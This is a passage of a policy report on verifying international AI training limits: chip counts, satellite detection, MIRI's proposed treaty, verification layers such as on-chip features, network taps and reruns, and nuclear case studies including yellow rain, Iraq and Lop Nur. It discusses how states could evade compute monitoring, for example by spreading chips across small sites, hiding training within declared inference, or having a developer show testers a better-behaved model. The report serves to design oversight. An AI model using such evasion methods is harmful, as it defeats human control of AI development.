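Outsiders can also put an upper limit on hidden capacity by counting chips. A state cannot hide more chips than the total manufactured minus those already accounted for elsewhere. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and about 3.4 million to smaller firms and unknown owners.

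Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, since a million H100s could complete 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, enough to reach even the most permissive of the proposed limits. That many chips would also need at least a gigawatt of power, so the practical danger is that a state would divide them among many sites.

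Tracing a chip to its owner does not show where the chip is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed only about 15% of the world's AI chips. Its later estimate of 46% refers to computing capacity, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but by either measure Epoch AI had not located most of the world's AI hardware.

The count is also weakest in the cases that matter most to an agreement between the United States and China. The chips attributed to China without a named company would alone exceed the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain. If a government cheated with the help of a well-known company, that company's chips would count as traced even if some were in a secret building.

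### Could a secret programme last?

MIRI's researchers accept that satellites might miss small clusters, but doubt that a state could keep a large project secret for long. Their proposed agreement would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Governments would find existing chips early on by collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified government projects have probably obtained their chips through traceable channels.

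The original definition of a cluster would have let a cheat spread thousands of chips over sites just below the registration limit, and older chips with a lot of memory were especially useful for this. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a correction that adds a limit on memory. By MIRI's own estimate, the correction nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

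Rahman rates chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers, limits on unregistered hardware and traditional intelligence work as the most effective responses to distributed training. He thinks monitoring internet traffic or restricting connection speeds would probably fail. He argues that distributed training makes a chip register more useful because it wastes computing power, so a cheater needs more chips. In his model, reaching 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as in a single data centre.

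How well a register works depends on who holds the sales records. The American government could easily obtain Nvidia's, but Huawei's are in China, where the government under suspicion could alter or withhold them. Beijing would have the same doubt about records from Washington. The United States could use outside estimates of Huawei's production instead, but even a small error in those could leave a large data centre's worth of chips uncounted. A government that expected an agreement could also set chips aside before registration began.

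MIRI argues that a distributed project would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could guarantee they would all keep quiet. The argument is strong for a network of that size, but the runs Rahman modelled a month later need far fewer sites, and the smallest need very few.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 1,000 people, the probability of at least one report is 63% in the first year and 86% over two years. With 100 people, the probability is about 10% in the first year and 18% over two years.

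The Soviet germ weapons programme suggests that even a 0.1% yearly chance of each worker informing may be too high an estimate for a closed state. At that rate, a workforce of 20,000 would have produced about 20 informants a year, yet Vladimir Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the treaty banning the weapons came into force. MIRI's proposal would offer informants rewards and a safe haven, but they would still have to leave the country or send a message without being caught.

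Rahman notes that a secret programme is usually more likely to be caught the longer it lasts, because every extra month gives informants and investigators another chance. A training run may be too short for this to help much. With 1,000 insiders and the same 0.1% rate, the chance of a report during a 29-day run is under 8%. Preparations take longer, since the state must also gather and install the chips. The first phase at Ulanqab took about 15 months to build, although a state that used an existing building could be quicker.

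The project would probably continue after the training run. Paul Nitze's argument that hidden missiles are of little use without detectable tests and training may also apply to a secretly trained model. According to Rahman, the computing developers use to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of what they used to train it. A state that wanted to use its secret model widely would therefore have to keep many hidden chips running for months or years, or run the model on declared chips and disguise this as permitted work.

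## Which AI rules could be checked from outside, and which need access?

How much a government can check from outside depends on which rule it negotiates. If a state has promised to build no new data centres, one satellite picture of a construction site may expose it. But satellite pictures won't reveal that a state is running a forbidden model on chips it has declared, because the data centre looks the same as it did when its work was legal.

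### Six possible rules

The table below applies to sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody has gone to great lengths to hide. Smaller sites are harder to check from outside under every rule.

| Rule | What a breach would look like | Can national detection find the site? | Can it show that the site is running? | Can it show what the site computes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new large data centres | Building work, then new cooling and power equipment | Usually | Usually, from fans, vapour and heat | No, but it rarely needs to |
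| A cap on total computing capacity | More chips than the cap allows, perhaps across many sites | Large sites only, so the total is uncertain | Usually | No, but it does not need to |
| Shutdown of known sites | Heat or turning fans at a known address | The address is already known | Usually, unless only a small part is running | No, but it does not need to |
| A limit on the size of training runs | A legal data centre working as usual | Usually | Usually | No |
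| A ban on certain research | People in offices, with a few computers | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Safety requirements for models | A model in use without the required tests or safeguards | Usually | Usually | No |

A shutdown is the easiest of these rules to check. Analysts know what each site looks like when it is working, so they only have to watch for signs of activity. The operator could help by disconnecting its transformers in view of satellites, a version of the "cooperative technical means" proposed for missile silos. But even an almost idle site can matter. If 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s kept running, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days while drawing about 6.5 MW. The owner could also shut the site but move its chips elsewhere by lorry.

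New data centres take many months to build, so satellites have many chances to photograph them. But an operator can multiply the computing capacity of an old building by replacing its chips, as Google is expected to do at Omaha. The ban's definitions also matter. If the ban covers every large data centre, outsiders need only find the building, but if it covers only those meant for AI, they also have to show what is inside. Panda and McKeon call such definitions "really annoying (and critical)".

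To check a cap, analysts have to add up many uncertain estimates. Suppose they study 20 equally large sites and are typically wrong by 30% about each one. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 7%. But if the analysts have misjudged the efficiency of a chip that all 20 sites use, every estimate is wrong in the same direction and the errors don't cancel. The total also leaves out any hidden sites.

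For the last three rules, finding a building proves very little. A safety requirement might require a company to test, before releasing a model, whether it helps people make biological weapons. Foreign officials could test the public version themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss models a state uses in secret, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a better-behaved version.

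### Why different kinds of computing look alike

Running a finished model, called *inference*, uses the same kinds of chips as training, in the same buildings, with the same power and cooling equipment. Both can keep a data centre busy day and night, as can weather forecasting or scientific simulation.

Power use varies somewhat differently in training and inference. Inference tends to follow users' daily routines, though an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work. In a large training run, thousands of chips often compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use can swing within seconds. A meter on the supply line could record these swings, but a passing satellite could not, because the cooling system evens them out before the heat reaches the fans. Some training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model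 writes many answers to practice problems and learns from the ones that score well.

How easily a compute limit can be checked depends heavily on its size. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about seven hours, so even an accurate power meter could miss it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole site for more than nine months.

Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

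### What access adds

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm four things: that the operator has described its work honestly, that the work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will target whichever check is easiest to defeat, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. Satellites help mainly with the search for hidden data centres.

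Baker and colleagues then propose six layers of verification, three relying on equipment and three on people. Each would cover all four parts of the job, so one layer could catch what another missed.

*On-chip security features* would make AI chips keep trustworthy records of their own work. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without showing each other the data. Some recent Nvidia chips already offer this, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could defeat the current versions. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. As of late 2026, these features are good enough for low-sensitivity work, but probably not for an agreement between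 rivals.

*Network taps* would record the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. This approach is promising because training requires much more traffic between chips than inference does. Engineers could add some kinds of tap to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device, though the design is still schematic.

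*Analog sensors* would measure physical quantities such as electric current, and inspectors would combine the readings with reruns of declared work. The operator would log everything its chips had done. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen entries on a small set of computers that both sides trust and check whether the results matched. If 1% of the entries were false, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. An operator could still leave a training run out of the log, so inspectors would need the sensor readings to check that the logged work accounts for roughly the amount of computing that the electricity use implies.

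Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this layer, including how to recognise code and data designed to fool the rerun. Small violations could also go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. The technique is still at the research stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, cites a set of recordings from Nvidia chips in which researchers hid episodes of training within declared inference.

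The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. *Whistleblower programmes* need no new technology, and an agreement could give staff a protected way to report violations. *Interviews* might expose a false declaration if two engineers describe the same project differently. Both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. States already use *national intelligence*, and it is the only layer that a state may be able to use without the other's consent. Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a less robust supplement, not as a layer.

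### Inspections and chip records

Inspectors could start visiting data centres as soon as governments agreed to let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor sites continuously. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. These would combine surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destroying sample chips to check their design.

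Inspectors would also need to know how many chips they should find. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. Krawec rates the prospect of getting a full list of the hardware in each data centre as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand one.

Export controls may provide some of the missing experience. The United States already wants to know whether the chips it sells abroad stay with the approved buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection as relatively established and proposes a newer method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres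 from the server. This would reveal that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to a neighbouring building.

### How soon the methods could work

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), is the most optimistic detailed assessment. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. It says outside methods are of limited use for such rules, because no state can reliably learn the details of all the computing in a rival's data centres. Outside methods would still make it harder for a state to leave a site out of its declarations.

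The scheme has three steps. First, chips or network devices produce a *cryptographic commitment* for each piece of work, a short code that reveals nothing about the data but matches only that data. Later, the operator sends the full data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together, which uses the code to check whether anyone has changed the data. Finally, computers there test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result, so neither government sees the other's models.

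The forecast is more cautious than it may sound, because Harack and colleagues made several pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They think new features inside AI chips would take years to design and spread, while separate devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused effort. But they admit that nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install network devices at scale. The five-year forecast also depends on serious effort throughout that time, and there is little sign that governments have begun.

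The field is still small but growing. Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a meeting of about 40 people as the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections, if governments are willing to allow them, can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet.

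### A worked case: MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI proposal with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, shows how states could combine outside detection with access. Within 120 days, each country would have to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. It would give a joint technical body a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice.

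Under MIRI's rules, a large cluster that is missing from the register is a breach in itself, whatever it computes. This makes the outside observer's job much simpler. Without a register, a government that finds a foreign data centre still has to show that the centre is training a forbidden model. With one, governments only have to detect undeclared clusters by their own means, while inspectors monitor the declared sites.

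| Clause | What national detection contributes | What needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Gather chips into declared sites | Finds large sites missing from the register | Counting chips and watching them being moved |
| Track new chips | Looks for secret factories and estimates output | Monitoring inside chip and memory factories |
| No training above 10^24 FLOP | Very little | Inspectors, sensors, and reruns of declared work |
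| Switch off chips that nobody can check | Shows whether a large site is still running | Confirming that every chip is off |
| No research towards superintelligence | Informants, and signs that experts have changed jobs | Interviews and auditors inside research organisations |

The training clause relies almost entirely on access. A developer would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and let officials examine its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. MIRI chose the cluster size to fit these limits. It calculates that 16 H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

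MIRI's researchers admit that the monitoring technology is not ready. They expect chips that outsiders can monitor securely from a distance to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose requiring owners to turn off any set of chips whose activity inspectors cannot determine. Satellites could help check that the chips are off, at least at large sites. The rule would be expensive because many chips doing harmless work might have to be shut down.

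Another temporary measure would be to connect chips with slow cables, so that they could serve users but not train large models together. This would work with the algorithms of 2025, but better methods of distributed training would weaken it. That is one reason the proposal also bans research into such methods.

The agreement's biggest weakness is that it forbids more than outsiders can find. A cluster of 17 H100s would have to be registered, but clusters smaller than about 10,000, roughly 600 times that size, are hard to spot by satellite. MIRI's researchers expect sites of 10,000 to be relatively easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For small clusters, the agreement relies on each country's own police and regulators, with foreign inspectors observing. That should work against a company hiding chips from its government, but much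 less well if the government is hiding them.

The draft provides for *challenge inspections*, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. But an Executive Council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would have to approve them, and Article III requires it to take such decisions by consensus. Unless another clause overrides that rule, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, to protect their secrets, so a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it there.

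MIRI's researchers suggest that governments could phase in the register according to what they can find. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be registered within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. The researchers acknowledge that this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

The research ban would be even harder to check. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview many of these people and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Developing an idea for a better algorithm may take only a few people and a modest computer, so detecting it from outside would require ordinary spying.

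The proposal focuses on training because its writers think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. As models take over more AI research, that judgement becomes less reliable, and limiting training alone will do less to slow progress.

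### What a government would have to build now

A government would need to start preparing to check compliance before an agreement was reached, because under MIRI's timetable it would have only four months to judge whether another country's register was complete.

A government would first need a baseline of known sites, with pictures taken during construction, dated signs of operation and an estimate of each site's power. It could collect these without anyone's permission. The IAEA already does something similar for nuclear programmes, with a database that gathers news reports, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day. Krawec reports that analysts, each responsible for a group of countries, spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. She thinks a version for AI would be one of the easiest tools to create. Such a database would be less useful for countries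 that publish little, so a government would have to add its own satellite pictures and intelligence.

The analysts would also have to test their accuracy by estimating the capacity of sites where somebody else knows the true figure. There is very little published evidence on finding small sites. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one site in 20, a team would have to find 59 out of 59 in a fair test. If it found 20 out of 20, it could claim only that it probably misses fewer than one in seven. Many of the test sites should be between 1 and 10 MW, where satellite detection begins to fail, and some should be in countries that build their data centres differently.

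A government making a chip inventory should start with its own companies, because it can require them to report their chips and will need that information anyway if it ever has to declare them. Harack and colleagues recommend that states begin by expanding their tracking of AI chips and the machines that make them. For foreign chips, a government would have to combine trade records with estimates of factory output, then subtract the chips it had located.

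All of this requires permanent staff who understand chips, power systems and satellite pictures, and who can explain to a minister how sure they are. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to develop their own tests for AI models and keep parts secret, so that developers cannot prepare for them. They suggest that states avoid putting AI data centres next to advanced military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could later visit with less risk to other secrets.

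There may never be an AI agreement to check, but Panda and McKeon argue that the technical work should go ahead even when the political opportunity seems unlikely. They say a lack of technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but the main obstacles have been political. The history of the test ban supports their advice. Better seismology might not have overcome Khrushchev's fear of spies in the 1963 talks, but it would have given the two sides less to disagree about. The first treaty to ban all nuclear tests did not come until 1996. But New START expired even though both countries had years of experience verifying it, so preparation cannot replace political will.

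Panda and McKeon also propose an exchange between verification experts. The American-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, held two years before either country ratified the threshold treaty, is a useful model. A similar experiment for AI could start with one data centre in each country. Visiting engineers would count the chips and measure the power use, and their government would compare the results with its analysts' earlier estimates from overhead imagery.

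## Would the evidence be believed, and what does watching cost?

The case for national detection starts with the fact that a government using its own instruments does not have to negotiate exchanges of engineers or other personnel. It needs nobody's consent to use them, and the observed state cannot switch them off. The risk of exposure discourages cheating. Because the government can check compliance for itself, it can sign an agreement with a rival it does not trust.

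All of this is partly true. The United States photographed Soviet silos without permission, but the Soviet Union was free to hide a shipyard under a roof. An AI site small enough to pass for a hospital needs no special concealment.

It is harder for a state to block data from another country's own instruments than from international ones. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) quotes a 2020 State Department report, according to which China frequently blocked data from monitoring stations on its soil from reaching the test-ban organisation. China can't do that to an American satellite. But it could try to jam or dazzle one, and a seismometer in a neighbouring country works only as long as that country is willing to host it.

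Uncertainty about what the other side can see may deter a state from cheating, the political scientist Jane Vaynman points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviets had learned secrets about US reconnaissance satellites, and congressional leaders asked whether the country could still verify SALT II. But a government that keeps its sensors secret has trouble showing anyone what they detected, and Vaynman says that accusations based on secret intelligence often amount to "just trust us".

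Even if a government doesn't need to trust its rival, its allies and its own legislators have to trust the government, which may have its own reasons for making the accusation. Most countries have no comparable systems for checking its claims. They can buy commercial satellite images, but a country that depends on someone else's satellites may lose access when it needs them most. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to a commercial imagery service that Washington paid for.

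### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made by fungi in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people vomit, bleed and die. An American laboratory had found trichothecenes, a group of fungal toxins, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. If Haig was right, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

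Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. Many of the grains were hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested it. Wild honeybees in the region leave the nest in large numbers to defecate, and in 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley were caught in one of the resulting showers in Thailand. Chinese scientists had explained a yellow rain in Jiangsu province the same way in the 1970s.

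The laboratory evidence also weakened when British defence scientists and US Army chemists tested further samples and did not find the toxins. With so few positive results, even a small error rate matters. A laboratory with a 3% false-positive rate would report about three positives from 100 clean leaves.

Bee droppings explain the spots but not the illnesses, and some later reviewers still think attacks of some kind took place. The US government has never withdrawn the charge. But it made the charge public before other laboratories had run blind tests on the same material alongside clean samples. Such tests could have been done quickly and would not have exposed any spy.

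Independent scientists make mistakes too. Meselson had earlier found the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak plausible. After Russia let him in, he led the team that disproved it.

### Iraq in 2003

On 5 February 2003 another secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite pictures, played intercepted conversations and described lorries fitted out to make biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991.

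The pictures Powell showed the Council were genuine, but analysts had misread them. The analysts identified lorries beside some bunkers as decontamination vehicles, which suggested chemical weapons, but ordinary water or fire trucks could look much the same. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council that movements at one of the sites could just as easily have been routine.

A presidential commission also reported in 2005 that analysts had mistaken an increase in US photographs of suspect sites for an increase in activity there. If a lorry stands outside a building one day in ten, an analyst with ten pictures a year will see it about once, and an analyst with 100 will see it about ten times, though nothing at the site has changed. Governments that increase their surveillance of foreign data centres before an agreement could easily make the same mistake.

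The mobile laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied.

Unlike in 1981, there was a second observer on the ground. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections, but did not find that Iraq had restarted its programmes. On 7 March 2003 IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. These findings helped to harden opposition in the Security Council, but they did not stop the war. Washington had been surprised in 1991 by how much Iraq had hidden from inspectors, and tended to treat an empty building as further evidence of hiding. More inspections will not change the mind of a government that reasons this way.

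### A small tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to muffle the signal and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban.

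The same day, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, responded that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd in rejecting the charge, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Floyd's statement was not enough to support that rejection, because the network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

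DiNanno had given a date but no time, which made the claim hard to check. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed three days of the network's data. He compared them with recordings of 76 earlier events in the region, a method that can pick out signals too weak for the usual processing. His program found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened at times of day that suggested mining. No analyst had reviewed the events, and Kitov did not identify any as the alleged test.

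On 17 February DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw supplied the missing details at an event in Washington, which Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026) records. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had detected a tremor of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 GMT. Others could now look for the same signal:

| | US government | Test-ban organisation | NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute |
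|---|---|---|---|
| What happened at 9:18 | One event | Two very small events, 12 seconds apart | A small signal |
| Where | Right beside the Lop Nur test site | Two positions in the area | The Lop Nur region, but not a precise place |
| Cause | Almost certainly a single explosion | Impossible to judge with confidence from this data alone | Possibly an explosion, possibly an earthquake |

The two positions the test-ban organisation published are about 59 kilometres apart, though locations based on such weak signals are rough. NORSAR found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they would be in an explosion. But Ben Dando, who heads its verification work, told NPR that the signal was weak and came from only one station, so it could still have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

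Even if the tremor came from an explosion, nobody can work out the explosion's size from it. Ford reports Yeaw's estimate of about 10 tons for an unmuffled nuclear explosion in hard rock. Liang cites National Academies figures that a cavity could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller in rock and up to 70 times smaller in salt. The same tremor could therefore have come from about 10 tons unmuffled, 200 to 400 tons in a rock cavity, or up to 700 tons in a salt cavity. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the salt lake there suits muffled tests, while Liang notes that China's known tests at the site took place in granite and other rock.

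Rodgers and Bermudez also compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but a test in a tunnel might leave no visible trace, and China could have used another part of the site.

The best argument for believing the charge rests on intelligence the Americans have not released. Ford, who once held DiNanno's job, points out that no seismometer could have shown that China was *preparing* tests of a particular size, so officials must have other intelligence. He finds the claims highly credible. PISM (2026), the Polish Institute of International Affairs, adds that members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it. These are fair reasons to think that American officials believe the charge, but many officials also believed their claims about Iraq, and outsiders can't check secret intelligence in either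 case.

The accusation also suited Washington. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing on an "equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. Beijing called the charge a pretext. Ford himself had recommended small American tests since at least 2024. These motives don't make the accusation false, but they give other governments a reason to want better public evidence than one tremor, which makes an explosion plausible but doesn't establish whether it was nuclear.

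### What a second observer can add

The time of the tremor was probably the most useful thing Yeaw disclosed. It let NORSAR publish its own analysis two days later and led the test-ban organisation to describe two events it had not mentioned before. If DiNanno had included the time in his speech, China's ambassador could not have relied on the claim that nothing had happened.

Open data could not make up for the lack of a second good recording, though. Another good station, ideally on a different side of Lop Nur, would have located the event more precisely and shown whether the P waves were also strong in that direction. Inspectors could have looked for radioactive gas soon afterward, but the treaty's inspection rules are not in force, and after almost six years any xenon has long since decayed.

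Outside review would have helped most with yellow rain, because other laboratories could have repeated the test. Iraq did get outside review, and the American government invaded anyway. Evidence works best when a government can accept it without much harm to itself. The CFC-11 findings, for example, persuaded China to act, and it could do so without admitting that it had cheated.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026). If the United States publishes the recordings, seismologists elsewhere will be able to test American claims against them.

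An accusation about AI could resemble either the CFC-11 case or the Iraqi one. If Washington claimed that China had built a huge undeclared data centre, anyone could buy a picture of it. If Washington claimed that a declared data centre was secretly training a forbidden model, the evidence would probably come from an informant or an intercepted message, and other governments would have to decide whether to believe it.

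### The price of being seen

States often don't let inspectors in, even though outside evidence is so often disputed. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in an influential 2020 article, "Why Arms Control Is So Rare". An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes either side to attack. Sometimes no amount of transparency meets both conditions.

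Suppose Belmar has ten missile bases, and Arden must locate at least six to be confident that Belmar is keeping to a limit. But if Arden knew where more than four were, it could destroy enough missiles in a surprise attack to win a war. Belmar will therefore allow inspections of at most four bases, and the two states go on arming even though both would prefer a limit. If Arden's satellites have already found six bases, the problem disappears, because Belmar has lost those secrets whether or not it signs an agreement.

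The theoretical case for national detection is that it lets states make agreements without giving away anything new. This also explains why those agreements have tended to cover large, visible objects like silos.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory partly on Iraq after the 1991 war. The inspectors were there to find banned weapons, but what they learned about Saddam Hussein's security services could also help someone overthrow him. He had some reason to worry, since press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on his government. Iraq's obstruction looked like proof that it still had weapons, but a state with no banned weapons may also obstruct inspectors to protect its other secrets.

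In a later article, Vaynman considers whether better technology would help. Better satellites usually do, because they collect information from outside and leave less for inspectors to reveal. The value of equipment inside the country depends mainly on whether the observed state can be sure what the equipment collects, which she calls *demonstrable control*. A fixed camera does fairly well, since the two sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector does worse, because he will remember what he saw even if the host confiscates his notes.

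She is pessimistic about using AI to analyse the data. AI would process more pictures and measurements than human analysts, but neither side could be sure what the other's secret algorithms might infer from them. To reassure the observed state, the monitoring state would have to explain how its system works, which might reveal its own secrets. She expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely. She bases these forecasts on the theory, not on findings from treaties that used the technology.

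### When one improvement creates another problem

The August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks applies this argument to its hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and could ask to visit if it found a discrepancy.

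The essay's central claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. More detailed records give each side more assurance but also reveal more about the other's industry, and reducing the detail leaves more doubt. Better analytical software extracts more information from the same records, about violations and about everything else. Politicians who oppose the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

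Even if a laboratory reports only its total computation each month, a rival can learn when large projects begin. If the figures for January to April were 2, 2, 2 and 9 units, the rival would know that something large started in April. Reporting once a year would hide the timing, but 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so the annual report might arrive many months after a forbidden run had ended.

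The essay proposes monitoring that reports whether a run is legal separately from all other information, and that lets the inspected state check what the other side has collected and kept. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is one attempt at this. Whether such a system would hold up against a hostile government is, according to the essay, conjecture. Governments would also have to consider what a rival might learn from stored records years later with better software.

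The essay explains well how things could go wrong, but it does not show that they must, and it does not measure how much a rival could learn from a given set of records. Some improvements seem to have little downside. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing new from a public picture proving that a data centre is switched off. The problem is worst for rules about what chips compute, where outside observation is also weakest.

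### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Much of the thinking about AI verification borrows from nuclear arms control. Panda and McKeon think nuclear experience offers some useful guidance here. They say good verification helps governments resist the temptation to plan for the worst case when a rival's technology might be extremely dangerous. Outside verification, they are more critical of the comparison. They tell AI researchers that "sometimes we don't love your nuclear-AI analogies", and Panda has written a separate essay with Chris LaRoche on what is wrong with them.

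The War on the Rocks essay uses the methods of arms control but not its strategic assumptions. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each superpower could destroy the other and neither expected that to change. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to give its rival early warning, so it would refuse monitoring even though the laggard would welcome it. An agreement is more likely if both governments expect any lead to be temporary.

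The nuclear record probably makes AI monitoring look easier than it will be, because nobody can completely muffle a Hiroshima-sized bomb, while a training run sends out no signal of its own. The political lessons transfer better, since a government with a list of unexplained data centres would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as governments did in 1963.

### After detection

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat worries less about being caught than about what will happen next. The injured side may do little, because the evidence is ambiguous, a response is expensive, or its leaders would rather save the agreement.

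Suppose a state expects to gain 10 units from cheating and has an 80% chance of being caught. It would lose 50 units if punished, but the other side would punish only one in ten violations it detected. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 50, or 4 units, so the state still gains by cheating. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 5. If the other side punished half the violations it detected, the expected loss would be 20 even with the original detection system. A government trying to deter cheating in this situation should work on agreeing a response before it buys more satellites.

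Iklé might have recognised how the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. NATO's members did not formally declare Russia in violation until December 2018. Russia still kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

The response to the alleged Chinese test is also unsettled. Yeaw said that Washington had sent cables to Beijing and Moscow and that future talks might cover ways to verify small tests. He also repeated that the United States would test on an equal basis, with the details left to Trump. Ford supports small American tests because he does not want the United States to hold back while its rivals learn. Rodgers and Bermudez oppose a return to full-scale testing. They expect rivals to learn more from a new round than the United States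 would, because it has already conducted more than 1,000 tests, far more than China.

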